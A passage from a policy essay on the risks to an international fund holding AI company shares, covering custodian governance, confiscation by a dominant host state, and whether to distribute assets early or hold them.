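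Members would decide who is in good standing with two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could not exclude a country alone, but it could block its return to good standing. A country that lost its standing would also lose access to AI-related trade. The other eight founders are close American partners that joined the sanctions against Russia in 2022, so the foundation's problem with allied custodians applies here too. A poor country on bad terms with the United States could not count on the other founders to take its side.

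Shared keys could also control the foundation's shares in the company. The company might issue them as digital tokens that move only when three of five custodians sign, so no single custodian could steal them. But the company pays dividends to whoever American law recognises as its shareholders, and Congress or a court could order it to ignore the tokens.

### If one state becomes far stronger than the rest

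These arrangements restrain a host state only while it needs something from other countries. According to Forethought, the other founders could today threaten to withhold chips, chipmaking machines, skilled workers, and market access from the United States. They could also supply China instead. These are serious threats from the Netherlands or South Korea, but most of the people an AI benefit fund is meant for live in countries without such leverage.

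Even the countries that have bargaining power could lose it. If American AI systems could design and build replacements for Dutch chipmaking machines, the Netherlands would have less to bargain with. A country with a much larger economy could also absorb the kind of retaliation Russia has used against Euroclear, and its government could pressure custodians everywhere. Five custodians that decided independently when the fund began might all come to fear the same government, and the chance of losing everything would then rise from 0.001 percent towards 10 percent or more.

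Trammell and Ho describe a similar problem within one country. Each rich citizen pays taxes partly because the others would support punishing anyone who cheated, and they would support it because they would otherwise be punished too. The owners of the machines might keep paying everyone else for the same reason, but a shock or a new bargain among them could end the arrangement. Between states, the arrangement works only if the rest of the world together can punish the strongest state. Otherwise, the payments depend on what that state's government and citizens want.

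A state that had become extremely rich might still want to pay, since it could support the rest of the world at little cost to itself. Bostrom points out that even a fraction of one percent of such a country's output, given as foreign aid, could fund a very large global payment. But he doubts that anyone can predict how states and donors would behave after so great a change.

A dominant state could freeze an account with one order, but it would need force or extreme pressure to take gold, power stations or data centres in other countries. The data centres would still depend on a supply of new chips. Money that people had already spent on schools, clinics or their own businesses would be the hardest to take back.

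The risk of confiscation is an argument for paying out early. If the foundation distributed a fifth of its remaining assets every year and earned nothing on the rest, only $33 billion would still be exposed after five years. Even with just a 2 percent chance of confiscation each year, an asset held for 30 years has only a 55 percent chance of escaping it. The risk would probably also rise as AI made the shares more valuable and the host state stronger.

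The argument for waiting is that the shares could become worth much more. Suppose the $40 billion in AI shares would grow to $400 billion if one state came to dominate, and there was only a 30 percent chance that this state would honour foreigners' claims. The expected value would be $120 billion, three times what the foundation would get by selling now. But there would be a 70 percent chance that the beneficiaries received nothing, at a time when many of them might have lost their jobs to AI.

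A fund for people who could not afford that loss should not rely entirely on the 30 percent chance. It could sell half the shares early, spend the $20 billion on things that stay in the beneficiaries' countries, and keep the other half of the shares in case the host state honours its promises.
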